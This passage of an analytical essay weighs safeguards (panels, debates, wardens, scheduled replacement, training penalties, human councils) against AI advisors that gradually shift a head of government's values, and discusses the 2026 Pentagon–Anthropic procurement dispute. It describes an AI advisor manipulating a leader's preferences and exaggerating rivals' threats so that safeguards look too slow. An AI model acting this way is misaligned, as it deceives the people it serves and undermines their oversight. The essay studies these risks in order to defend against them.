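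The agreement in this model comes from an honest attempt to reward good work, not from the employee's cowardice or the boss's vanity. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and keep its workers honest, even though they will then work less hard. For a head of government, the equivalent would be to keep her ratings of the briefings out of the advisor's training and pay the developer a fixed fee.

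When the true number later becomes known, officials can reward an advisor for accuracy instead of agreement. For example, they can compare its forecast of how many attacks a programme will stop with the record. But nobody will ever publish the correct weight for security against liberty, so the pressure to agree is hardest to remove on questions of value, where preference capture takes place.

Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, give another reason why a ruler might knowingly choose a worse advisor. A capable vizier is better at judging which plotters pose a serious threat, and is therefore more dangerous if one of them offers a bribe. Rulers, especially weak ones, therefore hire mediocre but loyal subordinates. Threatening to punish betrayal doesn't solve the problem, because a ruler who has been overthrown can't carry out the threat.

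An AI can't take a leader's office, but the company that runs it can leak her questions or withdraw its service. A leader with a fragile majority might therefore accept a weaker system from a friendly developer. She might also drop the finance minister who remembers her old speeches, since an independent minister can bring her down. A developer that expects her to lose the next election also has little reason to fear her threat to cancel its contract.

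Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, give a leader a selfish reason to want disagreement. They study a decision-maker who relies on an advisor for information, where the two want the same things but start with different beliefs about the facts. In their summary for general readers, they ask whether a difference of opinion could be valuable even if it brings no new ideas.

Che and Kartik find that a decision-maker can benefit from an advisor who disagrees, because that advisor has more reason to look for evidence. The advisor wants to persuade the decision-maker and also to "avoid prejudice", since a decision-maker may hold it against a known sceptic who reports nothing. But an advisor who disagrees also hides more of what they find. Given a wide choice of advisors, the decision-maker still does best with one who disagrees to some extent.

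In the surveillance bill example, an advisor who doubts that the pilot programme stopped nine attacks has a reason to search the police files, but also a reason to stay silent if they confirm all nine. A second advisor who believes in the programme would gladly report that result, so two advisors with opposing views should serve the leader better than either alone. Che and Kartik also find that the decision-maker must keep the final say, because an advisor who can decide has nobody to persuade and may stop looking for evidence.

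Their argument applies to disagreement about facts between people with the same goals. It gives a leader no reason to hire advisors with different values. How hard an AI searches for evidence also depends more on its training and computing budget than on any wish to be proved right. Finally, the argument shows only that the leader would benefit from disagreement, which is a weak defence if she enjoys agreement more.

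### Holding a leader to an earlier promise

A waiting period is a common way to protect people from passing wishes. If the head of government wanted to end the monthly review of her exchanges with AI, the rules could make her wait 30 days. The delay would help if she were angry or embarrassed, because such feelings fade, but it would do little against preference capture. A leader whose weight on security has moved from 0.50 to 0.70 will still want to end the review a month later, and she will have another month of briefings to support her decision.

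Requiring another person's consent to change a safeguard protects it better, provided that person's preferences haven't shifted along with the leader's. A legislative committee or a senior judge would be less likely than a minister to use the leader's advisor. The rule could also let her add a safeguard alone but require consent to remove one. A leader with good reasons for a change would then have to explain them to somebody, which is a small burden.

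### When there is little time

The experiments on panels, debates and wardens did not compare hurried decisions with unhurried ones. The argument about haste therefore has to start from arithmetic. Let *e*₀ be the chance of a wrong decision without further advice, *e*₁ the chance with it, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *c* the cost of an hour's delay and *t* the number of hours the advice takes. Waiting is worthwhile when

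(*e*₀ − *e*₁)*L* > *ct*.

Five independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time reduce the chance of error from 0.30 to about 0.16, if the leader follows the majority. If a wrong decision does 100 units of harm and each hour of delay does 5, that reduction justifies waiting about 2.7 hours. The table compares this case with five advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, and with the improvement Rahman and colleagues measured when people judged debates. In the last column, each hour of delay does 200 units of harm, as in a military emergency.

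| Extra advice | Fall in the chance of error | Longest worthwhile delay at 5 an hour | Longest worthwhile delay at 200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent advisors | 0.137 | 2.7 hours | 4 minutes |
| Five advisors with an error correlation of 0.4 | 0.082 | 1.6 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| A debate between two AIs | 0.069 | 1.4 hours | 2 minutes |

AI advisors can usually answer within minutes, so most of the delay comes from people. Five answers of 300 words take about six minutes to read at an ordinary pace, which is too long for the rate in the last column. A 600-word debate takes about two and a half minutes. At 5 decisions an hour, the leader could read everything, question the advisors and call two ministers. Most government decisions, including the surveillance bill, are much closer to this slower rate.

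An advisor could exploit this rule, because its result depends on how much harm a delay would do, and a leader in a crisis may get that estimate from the same AI she is supposed to be checking. An advisor that describes every rival as about to act would make every safeguard look too slow, without arguing against any of them. To guard against this, the defence staff could set the deadline before anyone consults the advisor.

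The rule also depends on the leader being able to recognize a wrong decision. Once her weight on security has drifted to 0.70, signing the surveillance bill no longer looks like a mistake to her, so a captured leader who calculates correctly will conclude that any time spent checking is wasted. The calculation is sound for disputes about facts, but for her values she would have to use the weights she recorded before the advisor arrived.

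Preference capture is slow, which leaves time for checks but makes early shifts hard to detect. In the two-year case, the leader's weight on security passed the threshold for signing on about day 261. Checks every three months would have happened twice before then, but by the second check her weight would have moved by only 0.05. A questionnaire with a few dozen dilemmas can't detect a shift that small.

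The briefings themselves offer more data, since officials can count 900 items in 90 morning briefings of ten items each. If half of the relevant items in the underlying reports concern security, and the items are roughly independent, the share of security items in the briefings would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Officials could then clearly detect a consistent slant of 5 points without interrupting her.

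Officials can also do much of the other work between crises. They can test how far the advisors' errors correlate, rehearse a debate format and change the advisor during a parliamentary recess. In an emergency, the rules could let the leader act on one advisor's answer, provided that officials put the same question to the full panel within a week. This check would come too late to change that decision, but it would show whether haste had made the decision worse and whether she was declaring emergencies too often.

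Impatience also affects her staff. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, an American official describes refusing to look at any work that the team has not run through AI at least once. A council whose papers had all passed through such an office would have little independent material left. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial AI at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. People in that position will be tempted to bypass any official system, whatever safeguards it contains.

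### When rivals don't wait

The argument from rivalry is that leaders who trust their AI advisors will beat those who don't. A government that acts on its AI's advice at once can sign the trade deal or move its ships while another is still holding a debate. The cautious leader also loses accuracy, because people with a warden rejected some honest advice. If AI advice is much better than what her staff could produce, each delay and each rejected recommendation puts her further behind. Eventually she drops the safeguards or loses office to someone who promises to drop them.

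But captured and misinformed leaders lose too. A leader who believes that foreign crowds will welcome her troops may start a war that she can't finish. Acting quickly makes this worse, because she will have committed more by the time the facts reach her. A rival with a slower and more accurate process could wait for her to make a mistake.

This reply is strong for false beliefs but weak for preferences. A leader suffers for being wrong about the strength of an army, but not for caring less about civil liberties than she used to. A captured leader with accurate facts may do very well against her rivals, and may do better than her earlier self would have if the AI has made her more ambitious or more ruthless. Competition between states therefore gives governments a reason to keep the safeguards that improve their forecasts, but hardly any reason to protect what a leader originally wanted.

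Even a useful check may be worth the delay only if the rival also checks. Suppose the panel of five independent advisors takes two hours and its improved accuracy adds 13.7 units, as in the table. If the rival government also stops to check, each hour of delay might lose 2 units, so the total loss is 4 and the panel is well worth having. If the rival acts immediately, each hour might lose 10 units, and the total loss of 20 exceeds the gain. When both governments face these figures, both checking is a stable outcome, and so is neither checking. The numbers are invented, but arms control has a similar structure. Each government would find a safeguard easier to keep if it could see that the other had one, but briefings are among the hardest things for a foreign government to observe.

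### What the Pentagon bought

The US Defense Department's choice of AI suppliers in 2026 gives some evidence of what a large government buyer rewards. According to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Anthropic's Claude had until then been the only model allowed for the military's most sensitive work. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the department's terms for its model, Grok, although officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude.

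In March the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. It then announced agreements with eight other companies to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, the suppliers accepted a standard of "any lawful use".

This only partly resembles the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Officials regarded OpenAI's and Google's systems as equal to Claude, and both companies signed agreements, so the department didn't have to settle for mediocre AI. It wanted a loyal supplier, in the sense of one that would not restrict how it used the product, rather than a system that would praise its plans.

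The department concluded that relying on one model was a mistake. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the lead in AI changes every month and that the first priority was to have several models. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, he says it is irresponsible to depend on any one partner. In its official release, the department says it aims to avoid "AI vendor lock". These reasons concern supply and bargaining power, not the quality of the advice that a commander or a president hears.

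Models bought from several suppliers for another purpose can still be the start of an advisory panel. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy advisor, told DefenseScoop that access to several models lets users compare their answers and learn that the systems differ. The panel would be smaller than the list of suppliers suggests, because Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. The remaining models may also share many errors.

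Speed also mattered. Michael told Vincent that military users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models, and found Grok "way faster" than both. He was defending a decision his department had already made, so his remarks are weak evidence about the models but better evidence of what a senior buyer thinks worth praising.

The legal dispute isn't over. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained AI might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear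 the case, and on 20 November Morse argued that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Jeong (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, adds that the Pentagon had aimed to finish phasing them out by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems. A government that plans to replace its AI advisors at intervals should expect similar delays if it builds one of them into many of its systems.

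This dispute involved one buyer and concerned weapons and surveillance, so it provides little direct evidence about a leader's private advisor. But other developers will have noticed it. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A developer that built in a warden or a preference penalty that the customer couldn't remove would also be offering a product with limits the buyer didn't choose. Governments may accept the same safeguard more readily if they specify it in the contract themselves. But the leader can then have her government remove it, unless somebody else must agree.

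### The designs compared

The table compares the designs by what each one requires, prevents and costs, and by who can switch it off.

| Design | What it requires | What it prevents | Time and money | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Advisors with different errors and leanings | Factual errors that at least one advisor has a reason to correct | Several systems to buy and test, and minutes of reading | The leader, by reading only her favourite |
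| Debate | Evenly matched AIs and claims that the judge can check | False claims, with much less protection for values | Minutes of reading, or hours if staff check the evidence | The leader, by not holding one or by narrowing the question |
| Warden | Recognisable manipulation and few false alarms | Steering within a conversation | Little time, but some good advice rejected | The leader, by muting it |
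| Replacement | Successors that lean differently, and a handover file that officials write | The build-up of one system's influence | Perhaps weeks of lost context at each change | Officials, often under pressure from the leader |
| Training penalty | A baseline and an estimate of her preferences | The advisor's reward for changing what she wants | Expensive to develop, but no delay when she decides | The developer, or the government if it trains the model |
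| Human council | Members who have hardly used her AI, and access to its records | Decisions that colleagues recognise as out of character | Hours to weeks of senior people's time | The leader, by sidelining members, unless the law protects them |

When a leader is in a hurry, training penalties and scheduled replacement should last best, because neither takes time when the leader is deciding. A warden should come next, followed by a panel and a debate, and a full council should be dropped first. This order follows from how the designs work, and the reading times above support part of it.

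When the pressure comes from the leader, the council moves from last place to first, because members with their own standing are the hardest to silence. Penalties and replacement schedules can survive if a contract or law fixes them, though a leader may tire of an advisor that pleases her less and ask for another. Panels, debates and wardens depend on her choosing to use them each day. The sycophancy experiments support the worry that people return to systems that agree with them, but they did not compare these six designs, so this ranking is an inference.

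A leader with rivals has reason to keep panels and debates on factual questions, since they can improve her decisions enough to justify the effort. Experiments with people support the claim that debate improves decisions, and support it less consistently for panels. Safeguards that protect only the leader's values have the weakest case, because competing with a rival gives her no reason to maintain them.

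There is firmer evidence for ranking the designs by how clearly they have been shown to work at all while people use them. In randomised experiments, wardens have helped people resist steering, and debates have helped them avoid factual errors. Panels have had mixed results. The evidence for councils is a long record of case studies, the evidence for penalties comes from simulations, and replacement is supported only by comparisons with auditors and diplomats. Wardens and debates, which have the best experimental support, are also among the easiest for a leader to drop. A government could directly test the rankings based on reasoning by logging how often its leader skipped each safeguard, starting the day it bought its first advisor.
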